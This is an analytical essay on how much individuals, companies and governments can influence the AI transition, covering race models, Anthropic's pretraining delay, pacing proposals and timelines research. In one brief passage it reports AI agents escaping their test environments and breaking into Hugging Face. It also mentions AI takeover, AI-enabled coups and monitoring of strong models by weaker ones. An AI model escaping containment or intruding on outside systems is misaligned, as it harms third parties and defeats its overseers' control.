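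For research, we may have no idea how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten. In an essay on problems of this kind, Cotton-Barratt imagines that a problem remains unsolved until the total work done on it reaches some unknown threshold. If that threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between x and y, the chance of success with z units of work is

log(z/x) / log(y/x).

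Suppose a problem in AI safety could take anything from one researcher-year to a million, with each of the six orders of magnitude equally likely. Every doubling of effort then adds log 2 / log 1,000,000, or about five percentage points, to the chance of solving it. If 1,000 researcher-years have already failed to solve it, the easier possibilities are ruled out, and the next doubling has about a 10% chance of success.

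Not knowing a problem's difficulty is therefore no reason to give up, but one more person may still add little. If doubling the work from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years adds five points, each extra year adds an average of 0.005 points. The five-point estimate also depends on the problem having a solution. If there is a 50% chance that it doesn't, a doubling planned in advance adds only 2.5 points. Cotton-Barratt mentions other exceptions, such as problems where part of the work is long and predictable and must be done before anything can succeed, or where a slow method is sure to work eventually.

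### When someone else would have done it

A person's work makes a difference only to the extent that nobody else would have done it in time. Suppose a safety method will be useful only if somebody finds it before transformative AI arrives in five years. If another team has a 10% chance of finding it each year, there is a 41% chance that the world would have had it in time anyway. If the yearly chance is 2.5%, as for an ordinary academic project, that figure is only 12%. With no deadline, somebody else would almost certainly find it eventually in either case, so the first discoverer would only have brought it forward, by about ten years on average at the 10% rate and forty at the 2.5% rate.

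Replacement is often incomplete for donors too. If there is an 80% chance that another donor would have paid for a project, a gift to it has a 20% chance of making the project happen. Otherwise, the gift frees the other donor's money, and the good it does depends on how that donor uses the money instead.

Duplicated work can still be useful. Merton criticised the argument that when several scientists make the same discovery, all but one of them were superfluous. Before anyone has succeeded, each extra team raises the chance that somebody will. If each team independently has a 10% chance of solving a problem, an eleventh team raises the chance that at least one succeeds by about 3.5 percentage points, while a fifty-first raises it by about 0.05. Merton also pointed out that scientists often overlook a discovery when it first appears. A second discovery gives them another chance to notice it.

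The 51 teams together have a 99.5% chance of solving the problem. The outcome depends entirely on the group, but it is close to overdetermined for each team, because any one of them could leave and hardly change the odds. An organiser who could persuade forty of the teams to work on something else, or a funder who pays for all of them, would have much more influence than any single team.

Even if humanity went extinct, another civilisation might replace it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals did not, another species would have a better than even chance of building a civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, there is perhaps a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. On these estimates, reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would raise the chance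 that some civilisation exists here by only about a quarter of a point. Preventing extinction is therefore worth about 75% less than it first appears if the replacements would be as good as humanity, but it keeps most of its value if they would be much worse.

### Effects that later events erase

People may change an outcome and still have little effect on the long run, because later events undo the change. Their long-run influence can therefore depend heavily on persistence, the length of time a change lasts. A reform with a 50% chance of reversal each century lasts two centuries on average, while one with a 0.1% chance lasts a thousand centuries.

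Garfinkel doubted lock-in partly because he thought the effects of people's choices rarely last. The major religions have shaped societies for thousands of years, but he found it hard to think of many other choices whose effects had lasted even for hundreds. He could think of even fewer whose long-run effects people could have predicted to be good or bad. He also questioned whether anyone could choose well, since a rule that looks wise today might do harm in a world that has changed in every other respect. In 2018 he thought it fairly unlikely that people would make any truly irreversible decision about AI soon, even if progress was fast.

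Forethought sets three conditions that an effect must meet to escape this objection:

1. It could easily have failed to happen if history had gone differently.
2. It can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole future.
3. It changes how good we should expect even the very distant future to be.

Garfinkel's examples cast doubt mainly on the second and third conditions. Forethought replies that past upheaval is a poor guide to future upheaval, because an unpredictable process can still settle into a stable state, as a roulette ball does. New technology has repeatedly overturned established powers, but it would stop doing so once people had invented nearly everything there is to invent. Conquest might stop as well. If defending a star system turns out to be much easier than attacking it, whoever settles it first could keep it indefinitely, and the original division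 of space would shape what came afterwards.

The essay also explains how a short-lived advantage could become permanent. Suppose a world government is secure for ten years. It uses that time to develop ways of staying in power for another twenty, and uses those twenty to secure forty more. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If it is possible, a decision could have permanent effects even though nobody yet has the technology to make anything permanent.

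These arguments answer the historical objection to the second condition better than the objection to the third. It is easier to judge whether some lasting choices would be good than others. Almost everyone would readily prefer a future without a permanent dictator, but it is much harder to say how to divide up the stars.

### Why danger alone adds no leverage

Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that a high risk of extinction does not necessarily give people unusual leverage, even though extinction seems to be the clearest example of a lasting effect. Preventing extinction this century does little for the distant future if something else is likely to cause it in the next.

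His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, supposes that every century carries the same extinction risk, r, and that every century humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Now suppose that somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks as they were:

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
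2. If humanity survives, it gains this century, worth v, and an expected future worth v(1 − r)/r. Together they are worth v/r.
3. The expected gain is therefore f × r × v/r, which equals fv.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion does not depend on r. If r is 20%, cutting it by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries. If r is 2%, the same proportional cut adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth fifty centuries. Either way, the gain is a tenth of a century's value. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century's value.

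Cutting a risk from 20% to 10% is probably harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%, which is a reason to compare reductions in percentage points. That comparison makes danger look worse for leverage. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, shows that reducing the risk by a fixed number of points is a hundred times more valuable when r is 0.2% than when it is 20%. The case for leverage is not much stronger if an action reduces the risk in every future century. When r is 20%, permanently cutting it by a tenth, to 18%, is worth only five-ninths of a century.

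The gain can be far larger if later centuries are more valuable than this one. If each century's value grows in proportion to its distance from today, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half the present century's value when r is 20%, and 50 times its value when r is 0.2%. But high risk reduces the gain more when value grows, because people are less likely to reach the later, more valuable centuries.

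Preventing extinction regains its value if the danger soon passes, as in the Time of Perils picture. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk stays at 20% a century for a while and then drops.

| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
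| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but can expect a long life if they survive, has strong reason to concentrate on surviving. If the same daily risk will last all year, they are very unlikely to survive whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

*High risk, low reward* finds little reason to expect such a steep drop in risk. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but did not explain how this would reduce the risk by so much. Uniting the world would help, since each country now suffers only part of the harm from a global disaster. But the largest countries already contain more than 15% of the world's people, and many contain at least 5%, so uniting them would make reducing risk at most about twenty times as important to the people deciding. Leopold Aschenbrenner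 has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety until the risk almost disappears. But his model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who worry about extinction worry about new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

The paper deliberately leaves aside the argument that AI could end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every risk. This is a large omission for anyone who expects transformative AI soon. If AI could bring the risk close to zero within a century or two, the bottom left of the table would apply, and preventing a catastrophe before then would be extremely valuable. But the extra value would come from the safety that followed, not from the size of the danger, and a forecast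 that AI will make this century more dangerous does not imply that later centuries will be safe.

In an online discussion, Thorstad accepted that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the Time of Perils would, on many assumptions, make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable. Suppose that existential risk is 20% in this century and 20% in the next, and that a safe future follows which lasts a billion years, with each century worth as much as ours. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 160,000v. A one-in-a-million chance of this scenario gives an expected value of 0.16v, which is more than the 0.1v from the simplest model. If each later century is worth a thousand times as much as this one, the expected value is 160v.

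Many people distrust reasoning in which a tiny probability of a vast gain outweighs everything else, a problem usually called fanaticism. A smaller difficulty is that the donor's money must raise the chance of the good outcome more than the chance of a bad one, and estimates as small as one in a million are rarely precise enough to show that it does. The calculation is more convincing when the probabilities are larger. Somebody who gives the safe future a 5% chance has a strong reason to act if they know of a project that would reduce the risk.

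### What historians say about inevitability

If large historical changes had nearly always been inevitable, we would have reason to expect that the changes AI will bring are inevitable too. *How Tractable is Changing the Course of History?* (Harris 2019), a report for the Sentience Institute, reviews what historians and sociologists think about this. Historians have moved away from both Marxist accounts, in which economic forces drive events, and the theory that great men make history. Most now hold a view between the two.

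Historians' opinions differ from case to case. They increasingly accept that the First World War depended on particular events, such as the assassination of Franz Ferdinand and the negotiations of July 1914. Harris finds it plausible that different events would have prevented the war. Some radical change in France was more likely to happen anyway, but the French Revolution could have gone differently and had different results. When Nick Beckstead asked historians whether the industrial revolution was inevitable, they disagreed drastically. Harris thinks it unlikely that the industrial revolution depended much on chance or individual decisions, which agrees with Garfinkel's doubts about the Englishman in 1780.

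So the evidence counts against a general determinism, but industrialisation, the case most often compared with transformative AI, looks the most inevitable. As with inventions, preventing the broad change seems harder than altering its form. Harris adds that other kinds of change may have been possible during industrialisation, even if industrialisation itself was not in doubt.

Even an outcome that was not inevitable may have depended on the weather, or on a private conversation between a politician and one adviser. Harris finished the project more convinced that chance and private decisions of this kind shape history, and counted this as a limit on what a small group can deliberately achieve. Jacy Reese, who edited the review, became slightly more optimistic. Reese had expected historians to agree more about inevitability, and studies of social movements to find somewhat lower success rates.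 Those studies also found that success was difficult and usually required public support or political allies.

These are two people's judgements, based largely on summaries of the historical research. They suggest that a small group can sometimes change the direction of a society, but that it usually needs favourable conditions it can't create itself. Harris mentions that AI could make this easier, because the values of a future superintelligence might depend heavily on a small number of researchers, executives and policymakers, who may be easier to persuade than a whole society.

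## What competition between AI developers leaves any one actor able to change

The researchers and executives who might shape the values of a superintelligence work for companies that are competing to build it first. Anyone who holds back falls behind somebody who doesn't. The competitors may therefore be able to choose between very different futures if they act together, even though each can change very little alone.

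### How competition narrows choices

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, worked on this problem as an academic. An old argument against technological determinism is that technology only opens a door, and people decide whether to go through it. Dafoe's reply, which he repeated in an interview with 80,000 Hours, is that military and economic competition "forces us through". The mechanism has five steps:

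1. A new technology gives an advantage to any group that uses it in a certain way.
2. Many groups ignore it, or use it for something else.
3. One group adopts the advantageous use and gains resources.
4. The others either copy that group or lose resources to it.
5. Eventually, groups that adopted the technology control most of the resources, whatever people wanted at the start.

Competition can shift resources towards hasty AI developers even if no developer changes its behaviour. Suppose a careful company grows by 20% a year and a hasty one that starts at the same size grows by 50%. After ten years, the hasty company has about 90% of their combined resources.

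After three years, however, it has only 66%. If transformative AI is a few years away, this kind of selection has little time to work, and most of the pressure must come from companies that cut corners because they expect to lose otherwise. A credible agreement could change that expectation, which leaves some room for influence.

Dafoe thinks that competition leaves some outcomes open. Scholars who study inventions in detail find dead ends and rival designs, and early on nobody knew what the bicycle would eventually look like. He accepts these findings, but thinks the scholars were wrong to dismiss larger patterns, such as how quickly Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war growth paths after 1945. He advises people to put effort where it will have a lasting effect and not where the system will cancel it out.

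He also believes that in a crisis much depends on the ideas and character of the few people making the decisions, which is partly why he went to work at DeepMind. Both beliefs can be true if those few people have some slack. A company has slack if it is far ahead, if its rivals must follow the same rule, or if the safer option puts it at very little disadvantage.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between speed and safety when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

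A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To win, the second team must choose a safety level slightly below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team prefers to take the risk whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the most safety the leader can afford is

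s = Δ/e,

or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the second team chooses 0.2. The leader only just wins, and there is a 60% chance of disaster. Here is what each could do about it:

- If both teams switched to full safety, the leader would still win and there would be no disaster.
- If only the leader switched, the second team would win with its safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise to 80%.
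- If only the second team switched, the leader would win as before, and the chance of disaster would stay at 60%.

The time is therefore pivotal for the two teams as a pair, because their choices together determine whether the risk is 60% or zero. But neither team can reduce the risk alone, and if the leading team tried, it would increase the risk.

More teams, more enmity and more information all make the race more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster if the teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1.

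| Number of teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

With more teams, the leader's advantage over the second is usually smaller. Greater enmity makes the second team less willing to let the leader win. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also adds to the danger. It does so because teams that know they are almost level also know that a little less safety could decide the race. The danger is lower if skill matters more than risk-taking, because leads are larger. If capabilities range from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, the 67% risk for two hostile, well-informed teams falls to 23%.

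The table is also a reason to be cautious about merging competitors. Five well-informed companies with an enmity of 0.5 face a 67% chance of disaster, and so do two well-informed countries with an enmity of 1. If each country combined its companies into a single national project, greater hostility between the two projects could cancel the benefit of having fewer teams.

In the model, safety always reduces speed, which may be too pessimistic. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes what happened to OpenAI after its AI agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set the company back by weeks to months. If carelessness causes delays like these, a company can take some precautions without falling behind, and it is in its own interest to do so.

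The model also assumes that one winner decides everything and that somebody is bound to win. The second assumption leaves out the possibility that nobody builds the AI until it is safe.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

In late 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months.

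The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay makes dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only 2–3 days later, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The figure is so small because the delay holds up one model, while much of Anthropic's progress toward later models continues. The company's staff can still look for better algorithms, run smaller experiments and improve existing models, with help from the AI systems they already have. Some of what they learn by January will make the delayed training run better than a November run would have been.

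Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60–90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. According to Lifland, even the short version would have more effect than the six-week delay if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, because the wait would apply to every new model.

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of several such measures:

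| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months until the same two milestones |
| Limit of 15% on the share of computing power used for research on capabilities | About a year until an intelligence explosion |

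The last row is from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). The company in its example uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, so limiting that share to 15% would cut the research by about three-quarters. Companies would move the freed computing power to serving customers and to safety research, and an independent auditor would check their figures. The limit has a much larger effect than a waiting period because it restricts the research itself.

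Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that during each wait researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Their figures are close to Lifland's, but they used the same model of AI progress, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that his medians come from very wide ranges.

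Critics who want a complete stop find these measures hopelessly small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 km/h. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of models separate today's systems from the critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to an 84-day delay only if research stopped completely during each wait.

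### What a delay can do besides delay

The estimate of 2–3 days is about when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic's stated aim was to make its next model safer and harder to steal, and six weeks of work on alignment and security could achieve a lot even if that date hardly changes.

A public delay may also change what rivals do, if they see it in time. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rose to 80% when the leader alone chose full safety, because the second team had already chosen a low level of safety. If the leader instead makes a binding public commitment to full safety before the second team chooses, the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster is only about 20%. A commitment that rivals doubt would have much less effect.

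Amodei argues that companies do respond to each other in this way, and he calls the process a "Race to the Top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

He also notes that Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and that a White House accord has since advocated similar steps across the industry. This is evidence that one company's example can spread, although the White House may have had other reasons for supporting those steps.

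According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic has to stay near the front to lead by example, and its success encourages others to go faster. Amodei's argument tends to obscure this drawback. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also observes that by Amodei's own account a company can still influence others from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up some speed without losing all its influence over safety.

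The small estimated effect is also a problem for anyone who values the delay as an example. If the delay really shortens Anthropic's lead by six weeks, it is good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, but other companies have a strong reason not to copy it. They could easily copy a delay that shortens the lead by only a few days, but it would be much weaker evidence of Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices. The commercial cost may lie somewhere in between, because customers could wait longer for a new product even though research has hardly slowed.

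Commenters on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) disagreed about how much the delay proves. One asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would now use its computers for the next stage anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

A third commenter, Roger Dearnaley, explained why Anthropic might reasonably refuse to stop altogether. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly, and a 60% chance if a less careful company moves quickly instead. Anthropic would then reduce the chance of a good outcome by dropping out, even though it thinks a 20% risk is far too high. The argument is sound if the figures are right, but any company that trusts itself more than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all do, none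 of them will stop.

### Rules that apply to every company

In 2022 the researcher Katja Grace argued that many people who worried about AI had for years been too quick to dismiss slowing it down as hopeless. People have held back many valuable technologies, including human cloning and the genetic modification of people, sometimes without a formal agreement between countries. Biologists organised a moratorium on certain genetic experiments in the 1970s.

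Grace also questioned whether AI developers are in an ordinary arms race, where the winner gets something worth having. If the first superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including its builders, a selfish company or country that understood this would not want to win. One that still wanted to win would need better information about the risk more than it would need a treaty.

The examples are less reassuring about AI than about technology in general. Few investors were ready to put hundreds of billions of dollars into human cloning, and countries without it didn't fear defeat by countries that had it. But the examples still show that the argument from competition needs evidence in each case. The claim that somebody will build it anyway is a prediction about how other people will respond to rules and risks, and their responses can change.

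By 2026 many people inside the companies wanted rules that would apply to everyone. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They argued that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

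An employee who resigns can usually be replaced, while one who signs such a letter is trying to change the rules for all the companies. The AI Futures Project's estimates show why that might be better. If the 15% limit would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, raising the chance of such a limit by one percentage point would add 3.65 days of expected delay, more than the estimated effect of Anthropic's six weeks. Divided equally among 1,386 people, that is about four minutes each, so the letter could be well worth organising even if no single signature mattered much.

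A government can restrict AI companies in ways that their rivals cannot. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an analysis in Lawfare. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a new model at the government's request. These interventions show that the state can quickly stop companies from offering a model to the public. They are much weaker evidence that it can slow research, because a company may still use a withdrawn model internally.

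In his November essay, Amodei outlined a broader law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, let outsiders test it and admit evaluators into their offices. The waiting period would apply to every company, and the government could block dangerous training as well as releases. In the race model, such a law would let every team choose more safety without losing its place.

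David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. The charge has some force, because a large company can pay for audits and risk assessments more easily than a new competitor can, and a company that is ahead may like rules that preserve its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic had faced this accusation before.

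But several parts of the plan would also burden Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from liability for harm. The most severe restrictions would fall on frontier companies, including Anthropic. A law could benefit Anthropic and still make AI safer, so evidence of self-interest does not settle whether the law is good. That evidence may matter more to whether the law passes, since politicians who distrust the companies could reject a useful rule because of who proposed it.

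Legislators would also have to choose something to limit that they can measure and companies cannot easily evade. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested shared limits based on pretraining loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help, but less than other measures, partly because companies could find ways to build very capable models without reaching it.

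All these schemes require companies to reveal more about their work. Information makes the race in the model more dangerous, but the teams in that model have made no agreement. A company that learns its rival is close behind may take more risks if nothing restrains either of them. If both have promised to stay below a limit, the same information lets each check that the other is keeping its promise.

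### When the competitors are countries

A national law removes competitive pressure from domestic rivals but not from foreign ones. Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. That advantage is much larger than its research lead of a few months. The leading American company may have about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could then match its rival's speed with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

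A single company has no such lead over its American competitors, so a slowdown that a country can withstand can ruin a company. But the argument depends on export controls that keep advanced chips out of China, and Parrack considers the possibility that they will fail. China might also pool its computing power in one project while American companies keep theirs separate.

Slowing American AI development might also slow China's a little. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and may steal algorithms or the models themselves. If American models improve more slowly, these companies have less to copy. By the same reasoning, better security at a company like Anthropic could protect more of the American lead than a six-week delay gives up.

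How much a country can reduce the risks alone depends on how much time it needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland believes making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead would allow. He would pause research now, use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and try hard to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

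The AI Futures Project's longer-term goal is to put off superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. A delay until 2040 would be very long, and it would require cooperation that doesn't yet exist.

In September 2026 the White House established a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei mentions. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but gave no details. The hotline could prevent a misunderstanding and might reduce enmity, in the race model's sense. But it does not limit how fast either country develops AI, so it is better evidence that an agreement is possible than that one is close.

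### The date, the safety effort and who controls the result

Influencing the transition could mean changing when transformative AI arrives, how much effort goes into making it safe, or who controls it afterwards. Competition limits these kinds of influence to different degrees.

The date transformative AI arrives is the hardest thing for one company to change, because its rivals continue and so does most of its own research. Delay is also not valuable in itself, since it may only postpone the same outcome if nobody uses the time well. Larsen and Dean think that even the year gained from their 15% limit would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable.

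A leading company has much more influence over its own safety effort. It can decide how carefully to train its models, how well to protect them and which outsiders may inspect them. Competition restricts the expensive precautions most. A method that makes a model both safer and more reliable may spread through the industry without a law requiring it, since companies would want it anyway.

When competitors are close together, influence over who controls AI can be large, because a small change in speed may decide who comes first. But one side's gain is then another's loss, so the benefit to the world depends on how much better the winner is than the company that would otherwise have won. In Dearnaley's figures, a good outcome is 20 percentage points more likely if a careful company wins than if a less careful one does. Raising the careful company's chance of winning by one point therefore adds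 only 0.2 points to the chance of a good outcome. A safety method that made every company one point more likely to produce a good outcome if it won would add a full point.

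## Whether an early arrival gives present actors more leverage or less

Many who work on AI risk believe that people acting now have more leverage if transformative AI arrives soon, because few others will have had time to start on the problem and the danger may be greater. They might seem to have less, since a safety method takes time to develop, test and spread through an industry.

Mia Taylor and William MacAskill weighed these arguments in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, which Forethought published in January 2026 as a rough research note. They use "leverage" for the expected impact of a strategy if AI arrives on a given timeline. They compare what people alive now could achieve in several possible futures, whereas the hinge of history debate compares people alive at different times. Someone choosing a strategy would multiply its leverage on each timeline by that timeline's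 probability and add the results.

### Automation by 2027, 2035 or 2045

Forethought considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development. If this happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very probably be responsible. The intelligence explosion will probably come mainly from better software, so it will be fast, and one company or government may gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power to dominate all its rivals. Outside the software industry, companies and governments will have adopted fairly little AI. The AI safety community will be rich from its investments in AI companies, but will probably run out of time to spend most of the money well.

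If automation comes by 2035, the United States will probably still lead, but China has a substantial chance of leading instead, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. Other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leading AI companies. People will have had about a decade to get used to AI as capable as the models of early 2026.

By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead. The AI safety community will have had twenty years to learn and save, though the field may be crowded or the important decisions may be made in China. Progress after automation will probably be slower than in the earlier scenarios, which could leave time to put large numbers of human-level AIs to work on safety.

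### Two ways to improve the long-run future

Someone can make AI takeover less likely, or can improve the future that follows if there is no takeover, for example by preventing a coup carried out with AI. Let p be the probability of avoiding takeover and v the expected value of the future without one, on a scale where the best achievable future is worth 1. If a future under AI takeover counts as zero, the future as a whole is worth p × v, and the two kinds of impact are

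value of reducing takeover risk = increase in p × v

value of improving the future = increase in v × p.

Suppose the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, p, is 80% and the value of the future if we avoid one, v, is 0.2. These figures are invented. Raising p by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002, to the expected value, while raising v by 0.01 adds 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. Preventing a takeover does less good if the future it saves would probably be disappointing, just as work to improve that future does less good if AI will probably take over anyway.

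Forethought objects that arguments about timelines usually consider only how much people can reduce the risk. The same reduction could do much more good on one timeline than on another.

### Reasons on each side

The most common reason to expect more leverage from an early arrival is that governments and large donors will have had little time to act, so each person already working on the problem makes up more of the total effort. The AI safety community is also unusually close to the companies that would build the AI, since many of its members work for or with them. Forethought expects this influence to shrink over time, because governments or Chinese companies may take over the most important projects.

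Delaney, who commented on drafts of the Forethought note, adds in *What timelines to act on* that people can plan better for an early arrival. They have a fair idea of how developers would build the AI, but it is less clear what work done today would help if AI arrived after a long AI winter and a change of method. Delaney also makes a "firefighting" argument that if the overall risk of disaster is low, much of it may come from unusually early arrivals.

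Suppose that takeover risk is 40% on the earliest fifth of timelines and 10% on the rest. Each group then contributes eight percentage points to the total risk of 16%, so half of the risk comes from timelines that together have a 20% chance of happening.

Forethought agrees that risk is probably higher if AI arrives early. Many safety plans rely on weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones, and this works less well if capabilities jump quickly. But today's AIs learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which may make it unusually easy to give them human values. An early superintelligence is more likely to be trained this way, so an early arrival may add less risk than it seems to.

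A later arrival, however, gives people more time to build up money, skills and knowledge. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Growth at those rates from 2027 to 2035 would multiply its resources by two to six.

The advantage of waiting for a group's resources to grow disappears if everyone else's effort grows just as fast. Under logarithmic returns, a unit of resources does a sixth as much good when the whole field is six times larger, so a group that has also grown sixfold would achieve the same as before. Waiting helps only if the group grows faster than the field, if returns diminish more slowly than this, or if there are better uses for the resources later.

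If transformative AI arrives later, there may well be better ways to spend money. Organisations could grow gradually, researchers would have time to train successors, and people would understand the problem better. Some possible dangers, such as coups carried out with AI, have received detailed public analysis only in the last few years.

### How good the future would be without a takeover

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated v for the three dates. They assumed that almost all of the future's expected value comes from the chance of a nearly ideal outcome, and that four things must go right to get one. Each probability in the table is conditional on there being no AI takeover and on everything in the rows above having gone right.

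| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything does not happen | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
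| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Estimated value of the future (v) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

"Good enough" values are ones that would lead to a nearly ideal future if people reflected on them properly. MacAskill gives some weight to the idea that few people have such values, which is the main reason his totals are so much lower. The difference hardly affects comparisons between dates, which depend only on the ratios. It matters more when choosing what to work on, since a lower v makes preventing takeover less valuable relative to improving the future.

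Taylor and MacAskill both put the highest value on 2035. Suppose a researcher could cut takeover risk by one percentage point if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035. By Taylor's figures, that is worth 0.01 × 0.27, or 0.0027. To do as much good in the 2027 case, the researcher would have to cut the risk by 0.0027/0.21, or about 1.29 points. By MacAskill's figures, it would have to be about 1.54 points. Direct work aimed at 2027 must reduce takeover risk by 29% more (Taylor) or 54% more (MacAskill) than work aimed at 2035 to be worth as much, before considering which date is more likely.

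Taylor's first row shows how the estimates work. For 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive advantage and China 10%. The chance that a tiny group then seizes control is 22% in the American case and about 50% in the Chinese case, so the total risk is

0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.24,

which leaves the 76% in the table. For 2035, the risk of a coup in a dominant United States falls to 10%, but China's chance of dominating rises to 30%. The two changes nearly cancel out.

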